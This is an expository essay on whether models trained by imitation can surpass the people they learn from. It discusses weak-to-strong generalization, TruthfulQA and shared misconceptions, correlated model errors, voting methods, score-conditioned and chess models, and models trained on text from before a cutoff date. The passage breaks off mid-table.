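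A theorem that Charikar and colleagues proved in 2024 for numerical answers makes the role of this knowledge precise. Let a be the correct answer, t the teacher's, s the student's, and E the average over all questions. Under certain assumptions,

E[(s − a)²] ≤ E[(t − a)²] − E[(s − t)²]

The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount of their disagreement. The theorem requires that the student can represent the correct rule, that it can represent any average of two rules it can represent individually, and that training finds the rule closest to the teacher's answers.

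Suppose the correct answer to each of two questions is 10, and the teacher answers 14 and 8. The student learned in pretraining to treat the two questions alike, so it must give both the same answer, and the closest fit to the teacher's answers is 11. The teacher's mean squared error is 10, the student's is 1, and the mean squared difference between their answers is 9. If the teacher had answered 14 both times, the student would have learned 14 and gained nothing, because it removes only errors that conflict with what it already knows.

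Disagreement alone does not show that the student is better. If the correct answers had been 14 and 8, the teacher would have made no errors, and the student's answers of 11 would have had an error of 9. Goldberg's formulas ran a similar risk, because they could represent only linear rules, and some of what the psychologists knew was not linear.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the guarantee to models that output probabilities. For classification, it proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error, which show that a poor teacher limits even a strong student.

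*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), by Lang and colleagues, analyzes when a student model can correct its teacher's wrong labels. Roughly, it can if most of the teacher's mistakes are close to similar examples that the teacher labels correctly, and if the student tends to treat similar examples alike. A student that copied a mistake would then also get some of those correctly labelled examples wrong. If the teacher mislabels a whole group of similar examples, the student can copy the mistakes without getting correctly labelled examples wrong.

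A strong student can also lose its advantage by training too long, because it has the capacity to memorize exceptions. The 2025 paper recommends limiting training for this reason. Ghiasvand and colleagues observed the effect on a set of science questions, where training five times as long on noisy labels lowered a model's accuracy from 42.3% to 40.1%.

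## Tests of errors that most people share

Averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it amplifies a shared misconception, a wrong answer that is also the most common answer. Suppose 60% of people give the same wrong answer to a question and 40% give the right one. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator is right 40% of the time, as often as the people it learned from. Lowering the temperature reduces this to 31% at 0.5, 16% at 0.25 and 2% at 0.1, and under greedy decoding the imitator is never right.

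Sampling many answers and taking a vote does the same damage. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer has probability p_w and the right one has a smaller probability p_r, a vote among N independent samples returns the right answer with probability at most

e^(−N(√p_w − √p_r)²)

For the 60/40 question and 101 samples, this limit is 13%, and the actual probability is about 2%. Condorcet showed that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on a two-answer question, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem extends this result to questions with more than two answers.

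A model with this weakness can still have an excellent average score. Suppose that on a tenth of a test's questions, 60% of people give the same wrong answer and 40% give the right one. On the rest, people are right 80% of the time and their errors are spread across different wrong answers. The average person scores 76%. Greedy decoding scores 90%, because it picks the most common answer, which is right on all the ordinary questions and wrong on all the misconceptions. Someone who looked only at the total scores would conclude that the model is more reliable than nearly everyone, even though it does worse than the average person on a tenth of the questions.

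### TruthfulQA

The best-known test of such errors is *TruthfulQA*, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and finance, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried their first questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they learned to write the other 380, which they did not try on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" counts as truthful.

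Under greedy decoding, the best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access and about two minutes per question. The model gave answers that were both true and informative on 21% of the questions, and the person did on 87%.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in one family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. This would be expected if the false answers came from imitation, because a larger model fits its training text better, including the falsehoods in it. To check this explanation, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these questions. The GPT-Neo/J trend is also good evidence because the researchers had not used those models to choose the questions.

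Still, the false answers may not have been the most common ones in the training text. The test's questions had to be ones "some humans" would get wrong, which could mean 60% of people or 5%.

The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable, and that scores seem to rise with size even among models trained only by imitation. It reports less confidence that this holds when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

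The multiple-choice scores were also flawed. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out was likely to be right. *Judging by the cover*, a University of Utah project, found another cue: 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This cue is hard to avoid in a test of misconceptions because the right answer is often "No".

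The makers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer of similar length and form. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, so they had probably not relied much on the paraphrases. The questions have been public since 2021, however, and newer models may have been trained on them and their answers. A high score today is therefore weak evidence that a model can avoid repeating a misconception that its training data did not correct.

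### How often models make the same mistake

More recent studies compare models with each other instead of with a list of known misconceptions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

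In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not select the correct answer when most models chose the same wrong one.

These figures do not show that the models learned their errors from people. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and human test-takers presumably converge on them too. Errors in the answer key would also raise the agreement, especially among accurate models, because two models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as sharing a mistake. Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet the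 choices of some pairs of models had a correlation as high as 0.35.

Models can fail the same question without giving the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of the 160, and 36 agreed on another six. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen ran 67 models, including leading ones from mid-2026, on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17. No vote among these models can score above 94.8% on those 330 problems, because a vote can only return an answer that some model gave. Based on how often pairs of models failed together, Chen would have expected all the models to fail only about 2% of the problems, not 5%. Pairwise correlations therefore understate how often a large group fails together.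 The count doesn't show whether the models failed the 17 problems because of a popular false belief or just because the problems are hard.

An obvious remedy is to combine models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

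p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. The share that both accept would be 4% if their errors were independent, 8.2% if the errors had a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36. In one comparison, the researchers read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, that share rose slightly. Picking a more accurate second model would often help more than picking an unrelated one. When the researchers used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

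### Whether a vote recovers the truth

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested voting directly. They had five open models answer yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, 25 times each, and compared single answers with votes within and across models. No method of combining answers helped consistently. On the factual questions, voting raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left three of the other four almost unchanged. On future events, every method did about as well as guessing.

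The results for expert knowledge are the least informative, though they look dramatic. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The exam's makers had kept questions that leading models of the time failed. For yes-or-no questions, this selects cases where models usually give the wrong answer, so voting was almost guaranteed to do poorly. The other tests had only 100 questions each, too few to detect a gain of a few points.

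Verifiers, programs that check answers, can't fully explain why voting succeeds in mathematics, although the researchers credit them. The votes that Bay and Yearick measured raised accuracy from 27% to 45% without a verifier. A better explanation is that wrong answers to open-ended problems often differ from one another, whereas everyone who errs on a yes-or-no question gives the same wrong answer. Even in mathematics, models can make the same error. On one set of problems where several of the five models erred, they converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

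Other studies also find that the gain from combining models depends on how different their errors are. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek produced trading signals, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By the formula for effective sample size, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

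Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and at least one model was right on 96.7% of the questions. Chen tried four programs that chose which model's answer to use on each question, and the most successful achieved only 9% of the possible improvement.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports the opposite. A single strong model wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem, and agreement among different models determined which one to return. On all seven benchmarks, this method selected better answers than a vote among the 12. In the best case, it raised the score from 36.7% to 56.7%. The paper attributes the gain to differences between the models' errors. So checking with another model can correct one model's habitual mistakes, but it helps much less when both have learned the same mistake.

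### When informed people write more

Voting among models is limited by what they learned, which depends on who wrote the training text. In the 60/40 example, the right answer becomes the most common one if each person who knows it writes more than 1.5 times as much about the question as each person who does not. If only one person in a hundred knows it, the factor must exceed 99. Such factors are quite possible for technical subjects, where most people who hold the misconception never write about it.

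Abreu and colleagues' selection experiment does not test this remedy, because its false facts were random. For some subjects, people who believe the false claims write most of the text. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them matter-of-factly, although TruthfulQA counts such claims as false.

### When the context suggests a truthful writer

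The shares also depend on what comes before the question. A passage that begins like a medical textbook probably has a medical author, and a model that has learned this should continue it as such an author would. If a certain opening triples the odds that the writer knows the answer to the 60/40 question, the right answer has a probability of 67%, and greedy decoding gives it every time. Sutskever's suggestion of asking what a very wise person would do relies on the same effect.

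The only direct evidence here comes from Lin and colleagues, who put different prompts before the TruthfulQA questions. One encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful and another encouraged the opposite. The choice of prompt significantly affected how truthful the answers were, but not how many were both true and informative. The encouraging prompt seems to have helped GPT-3 avoid repeating falsehoods by making it more evasive, without bringing out the facts that should have replaced them.

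This was one model in 2021, and later models may well be better at inferring who is writing. Even with a better model, the method can only favor experts over the public, or a textbook over a forum, so if the textbooks are wrong it makes the error more likely.

### When the false belief conflicts with other data

A misconception may contradict other things the same people write. Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but the training text also contains the wall's width, a few metres, and the distance to the Moon, about 384,000 kilometres. A model that combined these facts could work out that the belief is false.

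It is less clear that imitation would lead a model to correct a popular error. The training objective penalizes a model for predicting the wrong continuation, not for contradicting itself, and a model can store a popular claim alongside the facts that refute it. Krestnikov's small models, for instance, favoured consistent false rules that were more frequent than the true ones. Cunningham's proposal to have a model predict observations instead of opinions might avoid this problem, but it is a conjecture.

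Gorbett and colleagues measured how often errors shared by two models come with a visible contradiction. They paired each false claim with a true counterpart, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and anyone can see this without knowing the answer. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, they also both accepted its true counterpart in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the other cases, at least one model rejected the true claim, so the two models shared no contradiction that could reveal the error. A well-established misconception is likely to fall into this second group, because people who believe it also reject the true claim.

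### When later training rewards accuracy

Models with no training after imitation reportedly score substantially lower on TruthfulQA than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the later training. That training can teach a model to give the answer it has learned from reliable sources instead of the most common one.

Whether training strengthens a shared misconception depends on where the rewards come from. If a program checks answers against known solutions, an answer gains nothing from being popular. But human raters who choose the answer they believe will reward a misconception that most of them share, and training then strengthens it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes a reward based on peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what others answer. This reward does not require a truthful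 majority, and the paper presents that as an advantage over majority voting, which fails when most voters are wrong.

Training can also make models' errors differ more. In *CORE*, Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026) trained small models together by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. A model earned rewards for being right, for reasoning differently, and for recovering from a failure after a hint from a model that had succeeded. On problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, a vote among three such models was right 81.2% of the time, and at least one of the three was right 82.6% of the time, so the vote lost almost no right answers. The method needs an answer key during training, and if the people who wrote the key shared a misconception, the models would learn it.

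### Answers that are more popular than people predict

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to recover some right answers from a group whose majority is wrong, in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted, which the researchers call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

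Take the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose everyone knows that 90% would say yes if it were true and 60% would say yes if it were false, and that before thinking about the question they consider the two cases equally likely. Someone whose own evidence points to yes now gives it a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and so predicts that

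0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%

of people will say yes. Someone whose evidence points to no gives yes a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and predicts

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people make the first prediction and 40% make the second, so on average they predict that 73% will say "yes". Only 60% do. The method chooses "no" because it gets 40% of the votes, more than the 27% people predicted.

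People's predictions of how others will vote add information to the votes, because people who are right expect to be outnumbered, while people who are wrong expect others to agree with them. Asking people how confident they are is not an adequate substitute. Prelec and colleagues show this by constructing two questions that have opposite right answers but would get the same votes, with the same confidence, from ideally rational people.

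Across 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge items, people predicted that others' answers would split nearly evenly, so their predictions gave the method little information beyond the votes themselves.

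A pure imitator cannot apply this method by lowering its temperature, because the method needs predictions of other people's answers as well as the answers themselves. Some text contains both. For example, a person who writes that many people wrongly assume Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania is answering the question and predicting how others would answer it. But someone still has to ask the model for both the answer and the prediction, then compare them.

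To find the surprisingly popular answer, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked models what percentage of language models would answer yes. On the factual questions, the surprisingly popular answer was right about as often as the majority answer, with a difference of at most about two points for each model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Reversing the majority's answer would have worked nearly as well, since it was usually wrong too. According to an appendix of the paper, the method gave large gains on this test, but the results for individual models contradict that. It helped one of the five models by about five points and didn't help the others.

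The method needs an informed minority that anticipates the majority's error. Samples from one model are a poor source of such a minority because they all draw on the same knowledge. However, the models predicted each other's answers much better than they judged the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using these predictions to flag questions that need outside evidence.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derived the predictions from data instead of asking for them, by counting how often one model gives each answer, given another model's answer. They simulated four models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-option questions. Majority voting scored 85.1% and surprisingly popular voting 79.9%. An inverse version, which uses the predictions each model would have made had it answered differently, scored 90.5%, about the same as the best single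 model.

The researchers conclude that language models lack the biases that surprisingly popular voting exploits in people. Their simulation only weakly supports this, because it assumes that the models' errors are independent and that every model does better than guessing. Those assumptions rule out the shared misconceptions that the method was designed to correct.

A more relevant test used 13,886 multiple-choice questions on which at least two of four real models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right 17.2% of the time and the inverse version 18.7%. The best method, at 24.8%, was a weighted vote. It gives a model with accuracy x, on questions with K options, the weight

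log[(K − 1) · x / (1 − x)]

and estimates each accuracy from how the models agree with one another. With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 1.9, so one excellent model outvotes one mediocre model but not two. Even this method gave the wrong answer to three-quarters of the questions.

### Errors that experts share

Most of these remedies give more weight to people who know the right answer and less to people who hold the misconception. They can correct a public misconception such as the one about Philadelphia, because reference books contain the right answer and people who write about state government know it, but they can't correct an error that experts also make.

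Sometimes a minority of experts has information that the majority lacks. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to estimate the prices of artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and reasonably leaned towards a low price, so the vote counted that one fact once for every professional. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by accepting the high price when about 25% of them chose it.

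If no expert has the information, there is no informed minority to find. Prelec and colleagues say that their method gives the best answer in light of the evidence people have, and that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. Lowering the temperature, weighting the experts, and prompting for a wise author have the same limit. All these methods choose among or combine answers that people gave, so if every answer reflects the same error, the result does too.

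A good test would use a consensus that later turned out to be wrong. Until the 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium caused most of these ulcers. Researchers could train a model only on text from before that discovery and see whether it ever favoured an infection as the cause. None of the studies above did anything like this. TruthfulQA doesn't test this either, because Lin and colleagues backed each right answer with a published source, so the correction was already available for a model to learn.

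The nearest evidence is Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease. The features that pathologists recorded predicted survival only when the formula was fitted to survival times, not to the pathologists' own ratings. Medical records from before 1980 might likewise contain signs that infection caused ulcers, but to use them, a model would have to learn from patients' outcomes rather than their doctors' conclusions.

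## Experiments that ask for more skill than the data contain

The remedies described so far choose or combine answers that people gave. A more ambitious idea is to let a model learn how answers change as people become more skilled, then ask for the answer of someone more skilled than anyone in the data. Sutskever had this idea in mind when he suggested to Patel that users ask a model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but he thought there was a good chance that a smart enough network could extrapolate how one would behave.

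When Patel asked where that insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people. In his view, predicting text well requires understanding what produced it, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. A model that understood how people's characteristics shape their behaviour could guess what someone with a new set of characteristics would do. He thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

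Part of this is well supported. An imaginary person who knows both law and medicine only combines existing knowledge, and skill selection can supply that combination. The experiments with two-step facts also show that a model can sometimes combine what two demonstrators know. But Sutskever also had in mind someone with far greater mental ability than the rest of us, and that requires extrapolating a trend beyond the data.

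### Where the data run out

Suppose a model is trained on chess games by players rated 800, 1200 and 1600, with each player's rating included in the data. In one position, 20%, 40% and 60% of these players, respectively, find a good defence. A straight line predicts 80% for players rated 2000, which may be about right. In another position, 0%, 10% and 20% play a clever-looking sacrifice that weaker players don't notice. A straight line predicts 30% at 2000, but the true figure would be 0% if players at that level see the refutation and never play the sacrifice. Two models that make the same predictions for players rated up to 1600 have the same training loss, whatever they predict for players rated 2000.

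A model could get the second position right if it had learned why stronger players choose differently, for example because they look further ahead. But it would also have to be able to look that far ahead itself, and learning the reason does not guarantee that ability.

The wording of the request causes another difficulty. When a text presents a speaker as a genius, the writer is often a novelist of ordinary scientific ability, so a good imitator should continue the text with what the novelist thinks a genius would say.

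### Asking for a high score

Lili Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea in 2021 with Decision Transformer, a model that learns from recorded play in games and simulated robot tasks. It is trained only to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation, given the score that demonstrator went on to collect. After training, a user enters the score they want.

A perfect imitator that receives a situation s and a requested score g takes action a with probability

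p(a|s, g) = p(a|s) · p(g|s, a) / Σ_b p(b|s) · p(g|s, b)

where the sum covers all possible actions b. Suppose 100 demonstrators reach a fork. Of the 80 who turn left, 8 finish with 10 points, and of the 20 who turn right, 12 do. Everyone else gets nothing, so the average is 2 points. A model asked for 10 points turns right 12/20 = 60% of the time, although only 20% of the demonstrators did. If the score depends only on the player's choices, the model keeps following people who went on to earn 10, and always earns 10 itself. It does far better than the average demonstrator and exactly as well as the best. If the request is for 12 points, every term in the formula is zero and the result is undefined, so a real network's behaviour depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

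In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model often scored higher when asked for a higher score. In some Atari games, such as Seaquest, it beat the best score in its training data when asked for a score above it. This is real extrapolation, but it did not happen in every game, and where points accumulate steadily, the model may be able to beat the best recorded score by doing more of the same.

A theorem that Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 explains why success beyond the data is unreliable. If each step earns at most 1 point, the model's average score falls short of the requested one by at most

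ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here H is the number of steps, ε is the largest probability that an action has an unexpected result, and α is the smallest probability, over all starting situations, that the demonstrators reach the requested score. The theorem also requires the requested score to fall as the model collects points, so that it always equals the score still needed. With 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most 4 points if half the demonstrations reach the requested score. If only one in a hundred does, the bound is 102 points, which is more than the maximum possible score. If no demonstrator reached the requested score, α is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

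When scores depend on chance, conditioning a model on a high score can even make it perform worse. Suppose a safe option always earns 5 points, while a gamble earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the data who earned 10 had gambled, so a model asked for 10 always gambles and averages 1 point.

Conditioning also has trouble combining the good parts of different demonstrations. One player may earn 5 points in the first half of a game and none in the second, while another does the reverse. If both are in the same situation at half-time, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each situation can learn to play like the first player before half-time and like the second after it, scoring 10 points. A model conditioned on a score of 10 from the start has no 10-point game in its data to imitate.

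### Chess models that aim higher

People have tried similar requests with chess models. When Badanin asked Maia-3 to play at a 2800 rating, it played far better than the average player in its data, but there is no evidence that it outperformed the best. Users have also asked general language models to continue game records whose headers named world champions. In 2023, one of OpenAI's models prompted this way played about as well as a good club player, better than most chess players but much worse than the champions in the headers.

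Karvonen (2024) found that Chess-GPT's internal activity contained an estimate of the players' skill, although nobody had given the model any ratings. To adjust the model's strength, he computed the average difference between its activity on games by strong players and on games by weak players, then added this difference to its activity while it played. Its win rate against Stockfish rose by a factor of up to 2.6.

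The largest gain came in games that began with random moves. Such an opening looks like play between beginners, so a good imitator continues with weak moves. Adding the skill signal corrected the model's estimate of the players' skill and let it use ability it already had. The improvement was small in normal games, whose openings don't suggest beginners. Since the training games included players much stronger than Chess-GPT, the experiment does not show that steering can make a model outperform its best demonstrator.

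A direct test would label ChessFormer 1500's training games with player ratings, then prompt the model to play at 2000. Neither Karvonen nor Badanin limited the training games to players rated 1500 or below.

### Legal moves and good moves on unfamiliar boards

A model asked for exceptional skill often has to choose well in situations that its training data don't cover. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) separated two abilities this requires, applying known rules and choosing well. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's preferred moves in positions from Lichess games. They removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions, those that can arise only after a pawn is promoted, such as positions with three white queens. They then tested the model on these positions and stranger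 ones, without filtering out illegal moves.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model followed the rules almost everywhere. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which may not move because doing so would expose the king. The quality of its moves declined more. The last column exaggerates this decline for starting positions, where several moves are about equally good, but not for the puzzles, which have only one good move. The puzzle score fell only slightly, from 70.5% to 67.7%, which is evidence that some tactical skill carried over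 too.

Whole games give a clearer measure of strategy. In ordinary chess, the model came third in a tournament with Stockfish levels 0 to 4, behind levels 4 and 3. In Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a random order, it fell to fifth. Its rating dropped from 115 points above Stockfish level 2 to 124 points below it, which corresponds to scoring about 33% against that opponent instead of 66%. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last. It still won 45 of 250 games as Black, who must capture every white piece, a goal that never occurred in training.

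Against opponents on Lichess, the model's ratings in ordinary chess and Chess960 were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely on memorized openings and play worse when the pieces are shuffled. The model did not come close to its demonstrator's level in any of these tests. It lost to versions of Stockfish that were far weaker than the demonstrator.

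### Language models that stop at a certain year

A harder test, like the one proposed above for stomach ulcers, is whether a model trained only on text from before a scientific discovery can make that discovery. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, calls models trained only on text up to a particular date "vintage". In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a cutoff of 1911 to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

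*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that prompting a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what came later, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, developed a test for leaks of later knowledge, based on events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied. For example, a model that reads a company's statements from mid-2019 and names a pandemic as the company's main risk is probably using later knowledge. They found evidence of leaks when models predicted companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies.

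*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a newspaper summary of a report in *Nature*, describes an attempt at the discovery test. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that later helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, mostly imitating the phrasing of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

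The one near-success is hard to interpret. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so the general idea was already in old books. Someone who reads many answers and knows what Einstein concluded is also likely to notice the one that resembles his conclusion. A fairer test would fix the number of attempts in advance and ask physicists to grade the answers alongside decoys. It could also measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true discovery than to equally well-written false alternatives.

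Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a larger, 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They proposed testing it on later inventions, such as the helicopter, photocopying and Turing's theoretical computer, but reported no results for those. They did measure the probability it assigned to short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, which was lower for events after the cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s. This tests whether the model lacks knowledge of later events, and doesn't show that it can anticipate discoveries.

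They also showed the model a few example programs and asked it to write short ones itself, a skill that no one in its training data had. It solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its most interesting success, it was given a function that encodes text by shifting each letter, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Models trained on the web did far better, though the vintage models improved slowly with scale.

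Leaks remain a problem even for models trained from scratch. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but their model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used modern models to judge its answers and supply conversations for its later training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM, the 7-billion-parameter model described in *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from their books. They taught the model to follow instructions using answers that contained only words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

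They then compared several vintage models on questions about historical events and school science. An answer about an event counted if it gave correct information that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Last year of text | Harder school science | Earlier events known | Later events known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
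| Talkie | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect poor recall, because a model that recalls few events from before its cutoff would also miss most leaked events. If the models recall leaked events as readily as earlier ones, dividing the last column by the one before it suggests that 1% to 3% of the later events may have leaked. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, including one about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications that the catalogue dated by their first year, so later volumes got into the training data. A single such volume could invalidate a test based on one discovery.

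A bigger limitation is that two of the three models score close to the 25% or so that guessing would earn on science questions meant for schoolchildren. The questions' modern wording accounts for some of this, but a model at that level would probably fail to derive relativity whether or not Sutskever is right. The training data also contain little relevant material, with Royal Society papers making up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text. These failures are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling, and a clear success would be much more informative than another failure.

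### Taste and long-term judgment

Some people expect imitation to limit a model's taste, the ability to judge which long and uncertain projects are worth pursuing. Books and papers mostly record the projects people finished, not the ones they considered and abandoned. A model trained by pure imitation also never picks a project and sees how it turns out, which is how scientists learn to choose. The best taste often involves rejecting what nearly everyone in a field believes, but lowering the sampling temperature favours those beliefs.

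Zahavy (2026) makes a related argument about scientific invention in *LLMs can't jump*. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction derives consequences from a rule, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms because deduction had to start from them. Zahavy accepts that a language model might work out the consequences of those axioms, but calls it "structurally incapable" of inventing them. He thinks models would need a physically consistent simulation of the world to do so.

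The history shows that the observations did not determine the theory, but not that a model lacks whatever else Einstein used. He also drew on mathematics, philosophical criticism of absolute space and conflicts between existing theories, all of which appear in text. Whether an imitator can use them as he did is an empirical question that one historical case cannot settle.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues, which 张 also describes, further supports the argument. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, then looked for the law of gravity it had learned. The model predicted familiar cases well, but what it had learned implied a different wrong law for each system. It didn't need the general rule to make those predictions, but it would need that rule to extrapolate beyond familiar cases.

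However, much poor judgment is poor because it is inconsistent, and imitation can improve on it, as it did for most of Goldberg's psychologists. It might also improve on the choices of editors and investors. Text also records many outcomes. A model trained on decades of papers and their later reputations could learn what successful projects had in common, much as a chess network can learn from game results which positions people go on to win. This would help less when a fashion misled a whole field, unless researchers later recognised the mistake in print.

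Recent mathematics shows that AI can produce new ideas as well as apply old ones. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The system drew on ideas already in the literature, but Mullainathan called the result genuine conceptual progress because the system also introduced small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. The result does not settle what imitation alone can do, since leading models also learn by reinforcement. It also does not test whether AI can choose good problems, because Erdős had chosen this one.

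Researchers could test vintage models for that kind of taste without requiring them to invent anything. They could ask a model with a 1930 cutoff to rank the research programmes of the 1920s by promise, then compare its ranking with the opinions of scientists at the time and with how fruitful each programme later proved.

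## Comparisons in which experts are the graders

Few judgments can be checked against a century of later history, so researchers usually measure a model's judgment by asking experts to grade it. Cunningham pointed out in 2023 that if human labels are treated as the correct answers, nobody can tell when a model surpasses the people who wrote them, because any improvement on their labels counts as an error.

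### How an answer key can hide a better model

Suppose experts write the answer key for a test of 100 questions and get 10 answers wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, because it contradicts the key on those 10. An expert with the same training as the key's writers then takes the test, shares 8 of their errors and makes 4 more on questions the key has right. The expert scores 94 with only 88 correct answers.

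| | Model | Expert |
|---|---|---|
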